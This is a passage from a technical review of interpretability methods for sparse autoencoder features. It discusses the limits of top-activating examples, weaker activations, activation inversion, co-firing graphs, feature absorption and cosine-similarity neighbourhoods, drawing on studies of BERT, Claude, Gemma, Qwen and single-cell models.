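A two-dimensional example shows how the first two work together. Suppose questions about songs cluster around the point (10, 0), sentences that begin with dates cluster around (0, 7), and everything else lies near the origin. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the song questions score about 10 × 0.6 = 6 and the date sentences about 7 × 0.8 = 5.6. If a corpus contains only one of these two clusters, the top ten examples will all come from that cluster and look consistent, although the direction represents neither songs nor dates.

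The evidence that the corpora differ in this way is good, since a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activation vector. The evidence on clustering is weaker. The researchers measured how similar a ranking's top sentences were to one another and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the corpus, then calculated the overlap between the two distributions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for rankings in which annotators saw a pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are small. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they reported, from an average of 0.56 per ranking to 1.6.

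Unusual sentences also took up many of the top-ten places. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of them, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the outliers, so they don't explain it. An odd excerpt that turns up in many entries of a catalogue is still a reason for suspicion.

BERT did have directions with a consistent meaning, but the top examples were a poor way to find them. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, the researchers split a corpus into five equal bands by activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. This was true of 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs within a single corpus, but only 1.9% in all four corpora. That 1.9% is still far above chance, because five bands fall in order by accident 1.7% of the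 time in one corpus and about once in 13 million times in four.

### Does the illusion carry over to SAE features?

Strongest examples probably mislead less for SAE features than for BERT neurons. A BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence, so every corpus yields a top ten, whatever it contains. An SAE feature is at zero on most tokens, so its list can be empty, which misleads less than a list of the best matches available. The list can still mislead when a feature fires on two kinds of text, because it will show only the kind that the corpus contains, or the kind that activates the feature more.

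Comparisons with neurons also suggest that not every direction has readable examples. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet and use them to predict further activations, and the features scored significantly higher. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar result for image models. People rated features and neurons as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which was which. The sixteen raters who were not specialists also found the features clearer in every layer. If any direction in these models could produce a convincing list of examples, the neurons should have done as well as the features. But neither result shows that a feature's meaning would stay the same in another corpus.

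A more direct test uses directions whose meaning is known in advance. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) built one for each of 334 concepts in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. Each direction is the model's average activation over 48 texts that express the concept minus its average over 48 that don't. They searched 10 million tokens for the eight excerpts that best matched each direction, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, to use those excerpts to pick the concept from ten candidates.

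The judge was right 61% of the time with the eight excerpts and 43% with only the best one, compared with 10% for guessing. When it saw eight texts known to express the concept, it was right 99% of the time, so the errors came from the excerpts rather than the judge. The top examples were therefore informative but often suggested the wrong concept. For 128 concepts from computer code, the judge was right only 21% of the time.

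SAE features might do better. The directions in this test were often similar (the median cosine similarity within a genre was 0.73), and 10 million tokens may not contain good examples of every concept. But the judge only had to pick the right answer from ten candidates, which is easier than interpreting a feature in a catalogue without such a list.

### Twenty examples out of a thousand

Even when the examples come from the right corpus, a list of the strongest ones shows very little of what a feature does. Entry 95431 in a dictionary for layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B is typical. Neuronpedia lists its activation density as 0.037% but doesn't state whether this was measured on the 3.1 million tokens the entry's examples come from. If it was, the feature fired on about 1,160 tokens, and twenty examples show 1.7% of them.

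The other fields supply little of the missing information. The description, "concepts of similarity and relationships between items or ideas", could apply to a great deal of text, and no output token has a weight above 0.07.

The top twenty examples, 1.7% of the feature's activations, were chosen for being extreme, so the other 1,140 could all be about something else. A random sample would tell us more. If twenty randomly chosen activations all fit a description, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the feature's activations don't fit it. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 random examples that all fit.

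The way a catalogue displays an example matters too, especially for images. The image that activates a feature most doesn't, on its own, show which part the feature responded to. The vision transformer study found that features became much easier to interpret when the display also included the image patch with the highest activation and the class of image that activated the feature most. One early feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies inside a single patch of the grid the model divides its input into. This would be hard to tell from the full image alone. Text catalogues colour tokens to show where in the text a feature activated.

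### The Golden Gate Bridge feature at lower activations

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues tested how well a description holds up as activation falls. They took four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and drew roughly 1,000 activations of each from the SAE's training data. Claude 3 Opus then graded how well the description matched each text:

- 3: the description cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature.
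- 2: the description is loosely related to that text, or related to the words near it.
- 1: the description is only vaguely related to the context, or related to a more distant part of it.
- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole context.

For all four features, the texts with strong activations matched the description very well, but the grades fell as activation fell. The bridge feature's weaker examples included other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. A feature for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

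The team chose these four features because their meanings were straightforward, so the grades are probably better than a randomly chosen feature would get. A language model did the grading, although people checked some of the results.

The critic who objected to the browser's evenly spaced bands focused on the weaker activations in the same results. At the bridge feature's median activation, the text was irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own rubric, so the name might fit only a minority of the occasions on which the feature fires. The critic therefore considered it misleading to name a feature after its most extreme cases.

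Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that very weak ones probably mean little. They report that setting small activations to zero can make the weakest remaining ones fit the feature's explanation better, without making the rebuilt vectors much less accurate.

A feature's strongest examples can differ from most of its firings and still account for more than half of its total activation. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens, 900 times at strength 1 on miscellaneous text and 100 times at strength 10 on text about a bridge. The median firing is on miscellaneous text, but the weak firings make up only 47% of the summed activation. They make up only 8% of the sum of squares, which is closer to how the SAE's training counts errors.

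However, this defence treats each feature separately, while up to a few hundred are active on a token. If 100 features each add a vector of length 1, in directions roughly at right angles, their sum has length of about √100 = 10, the same as the contribution of one feature at strength 10. Weak activations that are negligible individually could matter together, and a catalogue that explains only the strong ones would miss their joint effect. The defence is safer for interpreting a strong activation than for accounting for the whole activation vector.

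Many newer SAEs have a threshold that removes the weakest activations, but the problem remains for activations above it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used a dictionary with such a threshold for Qwen3.6-27B. They had a language model describe 512 features, each from its 16 strongest excerpts, then asked a judge to use the descriptions to recognise other excerpts that activate the same feature. The judge recognised 71% of these excerpts overall, but only 37% of those in the lowest of four activation bands.

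### What weaker examples add

A human reader can deal with this by looking at examples from several activation levels. The reader writes a description based on the strongest examples, then checks it against weaker ones, one band at a time, and notes where it stops fitting. For the bridge feature, the result might be "the Golden Gate Bridge when strong, landmarks and other bridges when moderate, no clear subject when weak", which is longer than a name but describes the feature more accurately.

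Weak examples can also help to explain why the fit gets worse. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons, and some of them should look different on the page:

- The feature may fire most on central cases of a concept and less on related ones. The lower bands would then contain neighbours of the concept, such as other San Francisco landmarks.
- The model may use activation strength to express confidence. Weak examples would then include texts in which the bridge is hinted at or ambiguous.
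- Other features in superposition may interfere. Weak examples would then be about subjects with no connection to the bridge, and perhaps to one another.
- The description may be slightly wrong. The weak examples would then share some property with the strong ones that the description leaves out.

The last case is the most useful to discover because the reader can correct it. Suppose a feature's strong examples are all recipes, and the weaker ones are assembly manuals and exam instructions. "Numbered steps" would then describe the feature better than "cooking".

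Each band needs enough examples to support a conclusion. If a band shows five examples and all of them fit, up to 45% of the activations in that band could still be misfits, at 95% confidence. The case with 1,000 firings also shows why the critic objected to evenly spaced bands. Two such bands would give the 100 strong activations as much space on the page as the 900 weak ones, which would make the feature look far more consistent than it is.

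Sampling across activation levels doesn't fix the problem found in BERT, because every band comes from the same corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, so a catalogue could show a separate list for each. The lists should include activation values. In the BERT study, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two corpora. In the rest, every top-ten activation in one corpus was higher than all of those in the other. In those cases, the list with lower values may simply show the best matches available in its corpus.

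A feature's activating texts, however varied, can't show where the feature should fire but doesn't. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring such misses systematically, because doing so requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept. They did test the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and it had the highest average activation of all the features in every case.

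### Writing examples instead of finding them

Readers can also write a few examples of their own to separate explanations that hundreds of top examples fit equally well. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The feature could have represented Python errors, misspellings or something broader. It fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme programs, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of misspellings. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, neither of which involves a misspelling. They concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code.

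A computer can search for such texts automatically. Researchers first did this with image networks, where a program can start from random noise and gradually change the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. This method needs no corpus, but the resulting image may be unrecognisable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* cites 2020 work by Borowski and colleagues, who found that natural images explained activations better than the best optimised images of the time.

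The method doesn't transfer directly to text, because a program can't change a word by a small amount the way it can brighten a pixel. It has to swap whole tokens and test the results, which is slow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that two methods of this kind took 82 and 280 times as much computing time as their own method.

Their method, activation inversion, trains a copy of a language model to write texts that activate a given direction. The copy receives the direction in place of one of its input tokens and writes up to 64 tokens. The original model, which stays unchanged, then reads the text, and the score is

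s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where v is the direction, x is the text and hₜ(x) is the original model's activation vector at token t. The copy first learns from directions paired with matching texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for higher scores. Nobody has to label anything, and anyone can check a finished text by running it through the original model.

For an SAE feature, v is the encoder direction, because that direction determines when the feature fires. The activation rises with the cosine but also depends on the length of hₜ(x), so the text with the highest cosine does not always have the highest activation.

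The main test used 512 features from a dictionary of about 131,000, divided by activation density into four groups of 128. The copy had not seen this dictionary in training. It wrote 64 texts for each feature, and the researchers used these to estimate how often a set of 1, 8 or 64 texts would include at least one that made the feature fire. The last column compares the highest activation among eight texts with the highest in 10 million tokens of ordinary text, and gives the median for each group.

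| Activation density | Fires, 1 text | Fires, 8 texts | Fires, 64 texts | Best of 8 relative to corpus peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 50% | 62% | 76% | 0.23 |
| Second quarter | 93% | 97% | 99% | 0.94 |
| Third quarter | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0.92 |
| Highest quarter | 93% | 98% | 100% | 0.89 |

For about 30% of the features, the best of eight texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in the 10 million tokens did. A list of top examples therefore often shows only the strongest examples in that corpus, and a larger corpus would narrow the gap. In a related test with activation vectors from ordinary text as targets, corpus search reached a cosine of about 0.60, and each doubling of the corpus added 0.025. Puri and colleagues' corpus of 2.28 billion tokens is almost eight doublings larger. If the trend continued that far, corpus search would reach about 0.80, the cosine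 activation inversion achieved with a single text.

Texts that activate a feature more strongly can be less informative about it. One of the 512 features responds to reports of scientific findings. Its strongest synthetic text reached an activation of 17.0, compared with 15.7 for the strongest corpus text, but the top four synthetic texts were all close variants of a sentence about an analysis that identified known substances or genes. The corpus examples showed more of the feature's range, covering disease genes, a cancer drug and newly detected variants. By a standard measure of diversity, eight synthetic texts were equivalent to about 2.2 distinct ones, and eight corpus excerpts to about 2.9. Automatic descriptions written from synthetic texts were correspondingly narrower.

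In another experiment, synthetic texts scored lower than corpus excerpts but were much more informative. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted associations in the model, such as volcanoes and lava in response to "lighthouse", so they knew what each planted direction stood for. The synthetic texts contained one of the planted words 85% of the time. The best matches from 10 million short excerpts did so 2% of the time, although their cosine with the direction was slightly higher (0.088, against 0.066 for the synthetic texts and 0.065 for a random direction). Both percentages are upper limits, because each direction could point either way and the researchers kept whichever gave the better result. Excerpts that barely exceed the chance level are unreliable evidence, even when they are the strongest in a very large corpus.

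Activation inversion works worst on rare features, where better examples would help most. In the rarest quarter of features, eight texts failed to activate the feature 38% of the time, and the median best activation was less than a quarter of the corpus peak. In a dictionary of 2 million features for the same layer, eight texts activated 18% of the features in the rarest quarter and 79% in the most common quarter. The narrower features of large dictionaries may be harder to activate, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

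Good examples of the failing features do exist. In a separate sample of 1,998 features, the 231 that failed fired a median of 2,760 times in 60.8 million tokens, often far above the threshold. The failure rate was 38% for features that mark a place in a template, 34% for those that respond to a copy of earlier text, and 1.6% for those about a topic. A direction seems to convey a topic much better than it conveys the structure around a token, such as the third row of a table. Further training on the failures made things worse. In one attempt, the copy learned to activate 26 more features but lost 304 that it could activate before.

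A language model that saw 16 of a feature's corpus excerpts, but not its direction, did better than activation inversion. With eight attempts, it activated 85% of the rarest features, compared with 62% for inversion. But it needed excerpts that already activated the feature, so for rare features someone still has to search a corpus first.

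## What does it mean that two features fire together?

A list of co-firing features gives no reason for the links in it. At least five reasons are possible, and each has its own check:

- One feature is a general version of the other, as with California and San Francisco. The overlap should be lopsided. The California feature fires nearly every time the San Francisco feature does, but most of its firings have nothing to do with San Francisco.
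- The features are parts of a compound. One might respond to the day of the week that a word names, and the other to a space in front of the word. Each part should also occur with other partners, and a reader who knows both meanings should be able to predict the texts on which both fire.
- The features belong to subjects that occur together, as hotels and museums do in travel guides. The link should weaken when researchers count by token instead of by passage, and again when they count only within travel guides.
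- One feature helps to switch the other on. Ablating the first should then weaken the second. This can happen only between layers, because in a single run of a language model the activations at one layer affect only later layers. Two features of the same SAE may have a common cause, but neither can cause the other.
- Several features share a concept that no single number can express, such as a position in the weekly cycle. Each feature makes only partial sense alone, but their relative strengths follow a regular pattern.

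### Feature families in paper abstracts

In 2024 O'Neill and colleagues used co-firing to look for general and specific features. They trained SAEs on OpenAI embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. Each abstract was embedded as a single vector, so two features fired together if they fired on the same abstract.

The team kept only features whose descriptions predicted their activations well. They dropped the weak links between features and reduced the rest to a maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of links that connects the features without forming a loop. Each link pointed from the more frequent feature to the rarer one, and a family consisted of a parent feature and all the features below it. To find overlapping families, they removed the parents and repeated the procedure, for three rounds in all.

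A typical family had five to seven members. In the two smaller astronomy dictionaries, parent features fired with their children about 11 times as often as the children fired with one another. In the machine-learning dictionaries, they did so only 1.2 to 3.5 times as often.

These ratios are weaker evidence of a hierarchy than they look, because the parent is always a frequent feature. If a parent fires ten times as often as each of its children, and all of them fire independently, the parent will still share ten times as many abstracts with a child as two children share with each other. The direction of the links also depends on frequency alone, so a feature for telescopes could become the parent of one for a rare type of star, although neither concept includes the other. In a true hierarchy, nearly all of the abstracts that activate the child should also activate the parent, but the method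 accepted links with normalised scores as low as 0.1.

There is better evidence that the members of a family share a subject. GPT-4o wrote one description for each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family's members. The predictions had a typical F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, of 0.80 to 0.86 in astronomy and 0.73 to 0.80 in machine learning. However, only 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family that met the team's quality threshold.

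### Do features that fire together point the same way?

Li and colleagues tested whether groups of co-firing features also form groups in the space of decoder directions. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma 2 2B and counted co-firing in 256-token blocks for about 16,000 features in layer 12. An algorithm then used only these counts to divide the features into a few large groups, which the researchers call lobes.

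With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for long scientific papers. The lobes correspond to kinds of document, so co-firing at this scale mostly reflects shared topic and genre.

Li and colleagues used two tests to compare the features' geometry with the lobes they had built using the phi coefficient, their preferred measure. In the first, they grouped the features again by cosine similarity and measured how far the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above a baseline in which they shuffled the labels of the cosine groups. In the second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on the 20% of features held back. The result was 74 standard deviations above a baseline in which they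 replaced the directions with random ones.

Such numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with thousands of features even a slight tendency is many standard deviations from zero. In his atlas of single-cell models, Kendiukhov also grouped features by co-firing, and found that cosines were 0.075 of a standard deviation higher for pairs within a group than for pairs from different groups. If the cosines follow a bell curve, a pair from the same group has a higher cosine than a pair from different groups 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. Yet with eight equal groups and 10.6 million independent pairs, the same difference would be about 80 standard deviations from zero.

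The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues looked for large groups of features in a language model and counted co-firing by passage, while Kendiukhov compared individual pairs in a cell model and counted by token. A classifier can also combine weak signals from many dimensions that an average cosine misses. But the features that fire with a given feature may still differ from those with the nearest directions. Even in Gemma, where close neighbours co-fired more than random pairs did, the effect was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12.

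### A textbook with known topics

When a corpus is divided into chapters, they give an independent record of which subjects belong together. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* studied features from layers 20 and 21 of Gemma 2 2B on a biology textbook. The researchers first removed features for punctuation, formatting and general exposition by comparing activations on the biology book with those on a history book and a geology book. They then used a language model to check, from example sentences, whether each remaining feature stood for a biological concept.

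They linked the surviving features by Jaccard index at four scales. The table gives the share of total link strength between features from the same chapter, and the average distance between same-chapter features divided by the average distance between features from different chapters.

| Unit of counting | Link strength within a chapter | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% | 0.83 |
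| Paragraph | 81% | 0.78 |
| Subchapter | 58% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 23% | 0.98 |

Counting by chapter recovers the chapters worst because a book has so few of them that many unrelated features appear in much the same ones. Sentences and paragraphs give two features far more opportunities to occur apart.

The graph agrees with the textbook partly because of how its features were selected. The filter favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters, and a graph built from such features tends to separate by chapter. But the filter was applied to each feature separately, so it didn't determine which features would be linked.

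The same project interprets a single link by examining the sentences on which its two features fire. One graph connected a feature described as "yellow" to one described as "national parks". The sentences on which both fired were mostly about Yellowstone, so the link came from a place name and had little to do with colour. The labelling method gives a language model these joint sentences, along with sentences on which only one of the two features fires, and asks for a short phrase describing the relation. A reader could do the same by hand with any catalogue that stores activations.

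### Co-firing modules in models of cells

Kendiukhov's atlas is the most extensive test of whether co-firing reflects causes. It covers two models, Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on gene activity measurements from about 30 million cells. It has 82,525 live features from Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 from scGPT's 12.

A community-detection algorithm grouped Geneformer's features into 141 co-firing modules, 6 to 12 per layer, which covered 96.0% to 99.5% of the live features. scGPT had another 76. The modules made biological sense. For example, the six in Geneformer's first layer corresponded to cell division, immune signalling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control and the cell's internal skeleton.

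But Kendiukhov found little sign that the model had learned which genes control which others. He used data from experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time. Of the 100 genes he examined, 48 were transcription factors, which switch other genes on or off. Turning down a gene changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, but the changed features matched the genes that a transcription factor is known to control for only 3 of the 48.

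Genes that work together tend to be active in the same cells, whether one controls the other or a third gene controls both. A model trained to predict gene activity can use this pattern without learning which genes control which. Co-firing has a further limitation: PMI is the same whichever feature comes first, so it can't distinguish a controlling gene from its target.

The test's low sensitivity may also partly explain the result. Experiments changed only 2.5 features on average, and the database of known targets is incomplete. Kendiukhov retrained the SAEs on a wider range of tissues and got 5 matches out of 48, none of them among the original 3. He concluded that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than in the SAEs. He may be right, but the lack of overlap suggests that many of the matches in both runs were due to chance. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce 2.4 matches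 out of 48 on average.

The size of the modules limits what membership can show about a feature. About half of Geneformer's features matched no entry in the biological databases, and 95% to 98.5% of these shared a module with features that did. Kendiukhov notes that this is almost unavoidable when so few modules cover nearly all the features.

He also measured co-firing between layers and found that at least 97.4% of Geneformer's features had a strong partner in a later layer, defined as one with a PMI above 3, which means the two fired together more than eight times as often as expected by chance. He calls these features "information highways". One link ran from a feature for a well-known growth-control pathway to one for autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their own parts. Biologists know that this pathway regulates autophagy, but both features may simply respond to the same genes.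 Co-firing therefore can't establish that information passes from one feature to the other, as the name suggests. The natural check would be to ablate the earlier feature and see whether the later one weakens.

### Measuring what features do together

Some methods get closer to causation by using the model's weights as well as its activations. The textbook project has a second graph, separate from its co-firing graph, that links features in layer 20 to features in layer 21 through a transcoder. Each transcoder unit k reads one direction rₖ in layer 20 and writes another, wₖ, to layer 21. For a source feature a with decoder direction dₐ and a target feature b with encoder direction e_b, the strength of the link through unit k is

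E(a, b, k) = Σ gₐ · (dₐ · rₖ)⁺ · tₖ · (e_b · wₖ)⁺ · g_b

The sum runs over the tokens of a chosen text. The numbers gₐ and g_b are 1 when their features are active and 0 otherwise, tₖ is the unit's activation, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. A link therefore requires that both features and the unit are active on the same token, that the source feature raises the unit's activation, and that the unit raises the target feature's activation. These conditions rule out many pairs that share only a topic. A link still doesn't show that the target would be inactive without the source, because the target may have other inputs, and the researchers don't claim that their links are unique causes.

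*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures whether two features act on the same neurons. A crosscoder is like an SAE but learns a single dictionary for several layers at once. At each MLP neuron, one active feature i usually contributes most to the neuron's input. The interaction of another feature j with it is proportional to

‖vₖ‖ · |uⱼ cⱼₖ|

where uⱼ is the activation of feature j, cⱼₖ is the input that j gives neuron k per unit of activation, and ‖vₖ‖ is the size of the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. Features have to be active together to interact, but they can fire together without interacting if they act on different neurons.

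The researchers tested the measure on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They grouped 1,536 features into 73 clusters by interaction strength, then showed GPT-4o the descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked which of five other features belonged with them. GPT-4o was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so features that act on the same neurons often have related meanings. But plain co-firing might do as well, and a comparison would show how much the new measure adds. The researchers averaged each pair's interaction only over tokens where it was above zero, so a pair that fires together once can rank highly, as with PMI.

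The measure captures shared input more than interaction in the strict sense, despite its name. If two features give inputs of 2 and 1 to a ReLU neuron with no constant term, its output is 3, the sum of what each would produce alone. If the inputs are 2 and −1, the output is 1, although the features alone would produce 2 and 0, so the second feature changes the effect of the first. The measure gives both cases the same score. The researchers compared it with a standard measure of departures from simple addition, which needs far more computation, and ablations based on the two gave qualitatively similar results.

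Their ablations also show how much an entry can miss by treating features separately. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron of the second layer, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of its full reconstruction's performance, while a crosscoder trained to avoid interactions retained 63%. This suggests that in the ordinary crosscoder, the weaker features at each neuron mattered a great deal in combination.

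### Groups that need a joint reading

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), looked for groups of features that make more sense together than separately. They used dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features for GPT-2 small and Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, and counted the tokens on which each pair of features fired together. They then removed weak links between features until no connected group had more than 200 members.

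Only a small share of features formed clusters. As dictionaries grew, the clusters got smaller and features fired together less often. Most features within a cluster still had a clear meaning of their own.

One exception is a pair of features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of which fires on "some of" and the other on "all of". Both fire on phrases with meanings in between. As the phrase moves from "many of" to "almost all of", the first feature weakens and the second strengthens. An entry for either feature alone would make these phrases look like weak or imprecise examples, even though the two features together represent them quite precisely.

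Features in one GPT-2 small cluster fire together for a different reason. They correspond to different uses of "how", as in "how are you?" and "you don't realise how tough this is", and more than one fires when the text leaves the meaning open. Clarke and colleagues suggest that such co-firing could measure a model's uncertainty about a word, though they would need to show that the features' relative activation strengths predict which meaning the model goes on to use.

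Days of the week are the clearest case of one concept spread over several features. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that a model's representations of the seven days form a circle. An SAE needs several features to cover the circle because a single direction can only represent how much of something is present. To see the circle, a reader has to plot the activations of these features together.

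Clarke and colleagues found that most features are isolated, while Kendiukhov's modules include nearly every feature. Much of the difference comes from the methods, so both percentages reflect the method as well as the model. Kendiukhov kept every link that passed a significance test and then assigned features to communities, so a feature with a few modest links still got a module. Clarke and colleagues kept only the strongest links by Jaccard index, so a general feature and a rare specific one could both count as isolated even if the general feature fired every time the specific one did.

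Co-firing can also be an artefact. In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found strong links between features that fired on the special token marking the start of a text, and had to exclude such tokens before the clusters made sense.

### Why related features may never fire together

Two closely related features can be missing from each other's lists of co-firing features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied the most important case and named it feature absorption. In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire on cases where a more specific feature fires instead.

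The sparsity penalty can keep two features from firing together even when the input has both properties. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" with two directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present on the word "short". If an SAE has one feature for each direction, both must fire, which adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Alternatively, the "short" feature can learn the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, and the "starts with S" feature need not fire. The rebuilt vector is the same but the penalty is only about 1.41, so training favours the second solution.

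Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known directions and an SAE with four features. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one direction (the specific one) occurred only alongside another (the general one), the SAE's feature for the general direction fired only when the specific direction was absent. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

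To look for absorption in real models, researchers needed a concept for which they knew every correct case, so they chose the first letter of a word. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words followed by their first letters, then a new word. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the new word's activation vectors to find the direction that represents each letter, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe. No SAE's features identified first letters as well as the probes did.

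In one layer 3 dictionary, feature 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Feature 1085, which responds to forms of "short", fired instead. The cosine similarity between feature 1085's decoder direction and the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 did on other words, so it added about as much of the probe's S direction.

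Two ablations showed that the model used this part of the feature. Removing feature 1085 reduced the score for the letter S, relative to the other letters, far more than removing any other feature did. Removing everything in feature 1085 except the S direction had no significant effect. The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity is unlikely to solve the problem.

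Absorption can easily make related features look unrelated in a catalogue. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 tokens start with S and 20 of those are "short". Without absorption, the "starts with S" and "short" features would fire together on all 20, compared with 2 expected by chance, for a PMI of 3.3 bits. With absorption, they never fire together, and the PMI is −∞. Two concepts that exclude each other, such as Monday and Tuesday, would have the same score.

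Feature splitting can remove links too. In another dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". No token can start with both, so the two features won't co-fire on a token, even though they split a single concept. Two features count as a split if a probe using both identifies the letter much better than a probe using either one alone. *Tree SAE* (2026) applies the same test and counts a split when the extra feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

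First letters form an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" always starts with S, so absorption could be less complete where the general concept is only usually present. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. It also distinguishes full absorption, where none of a concept's main features fire and another feature supplies at least 40% of the concept's direction, from partial absorption, where the main features still fire but supply too little of it.

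Absorption also complicates the finding that features co-fire less in larger dictionaries. Clarke and colleagues consider the decline reassuring because it suggests that narrower features are easier to interpret independently. But co-firing would also decline if narrow features absorbed general ones, and the general features would then be less reliable than they appear.

So the lack of a co-firing link is only weak evidence that two features are unrelated. Counting by passage will sometimes reveal the link, since a California feature that doesn't fire on "San Francisco" may still fire on other words nearby. It won't help with "short", because the words around it are no more likely than usual to start with S. In that case, the way to test for a link is to ablate the specific feature and check whether the model also loses the general property.

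## What does it mean that two features point in similar directions?

Comparing directions can reveal a relationship between features that never fire together. In the toy case of absorption, the "short" and "starts with S" features never fire together, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The real case in Gemma 2 2B would have been much harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues measured the cosine between each of its two features and the S probe. If the features share only the S direction, those measurements imply a cosine of about 0.07 between them. The nearest of 16,384 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with either feature, so each feature could easily be missing from the other's list of nearest directions.

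### Similar directions, similar effects

Neighbours in a catalogue should affect the rest of the model in similar ways because later layers receive only the activation vector, and a feature changes that vector along its decoder direction. Let y be some output of the model, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens, and let g be its gradient, the vector that gives how fast y changes as each number in the activation vector changes. Templeton and colleagues approximate the effect of feature i on y as

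fᵢ(x) (g · dᵢ)

In their case studies, this estimate had a correlation of 0.8 with the effect they measured by setting the feature to zero.

Two features with the same direction have the same estimated effect per unit of activation. If gradients were equally likely to point in any direction, the correlation between two features' estimated effects, g · dᵢ and g · dⱼ, would equal the cosine similarity of their directions, dᵢ and dⱼ. At a cosine of 0.9, one feature's effects would account for 81% of the variance in the other's. At 0.5 they would account for 25%, and at 0.3, which is still far above chance in a large model, for only 9%.

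Real gradients don't point evenly in all directions, so even close neighbours can have different effects. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.9, the second is 0.9 times the first plus about 0.44 times a perpendicular direction of length 1. If y rises by 1 per unit along the first direction and falls by 3 per unit along the perpendicular one, the first feature has an effect of +1 and the second about −0.4. The gradient also changes from text to text, so two features that fire on different texts may have different effects for that reason alone.

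None of this depends on when the features fire, which the encoder decides, so close neighbours such as Monday and Tuesday may never share a token. The reverse is possible too, as an identity in Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, makes clear. Suppose every text about a cat is also about a pet, and the model represents it as p + c, where p and c are directions of length 1 at right angles. One dictionary could have a pet feature with direction p and a cat feature with direction c, both at strength 1. Another could keep p for pets but use c − p for cats, with the pet feature at strength 2:

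2p + (c − p) = p + c

In both dictionaries, the pet feature fires on all pets and the cat feature on all cats, but the cosine between the two features is 0 in the first and −0.71 in the second. If an SAE only limits how many features fire on each input, training doesn't favour either dictionary. The penalty in the loss L favours the first, because its total activity is 2 instead of 3.41.

### The neighbourhoods of the bridge and of inner conflict

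In 2024 Templeton and colleagues used cosine similarity to explore the features near several chosen ones in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Those further out were for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, which is near the city. Those further still were for tourist attractions in Europe, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland.

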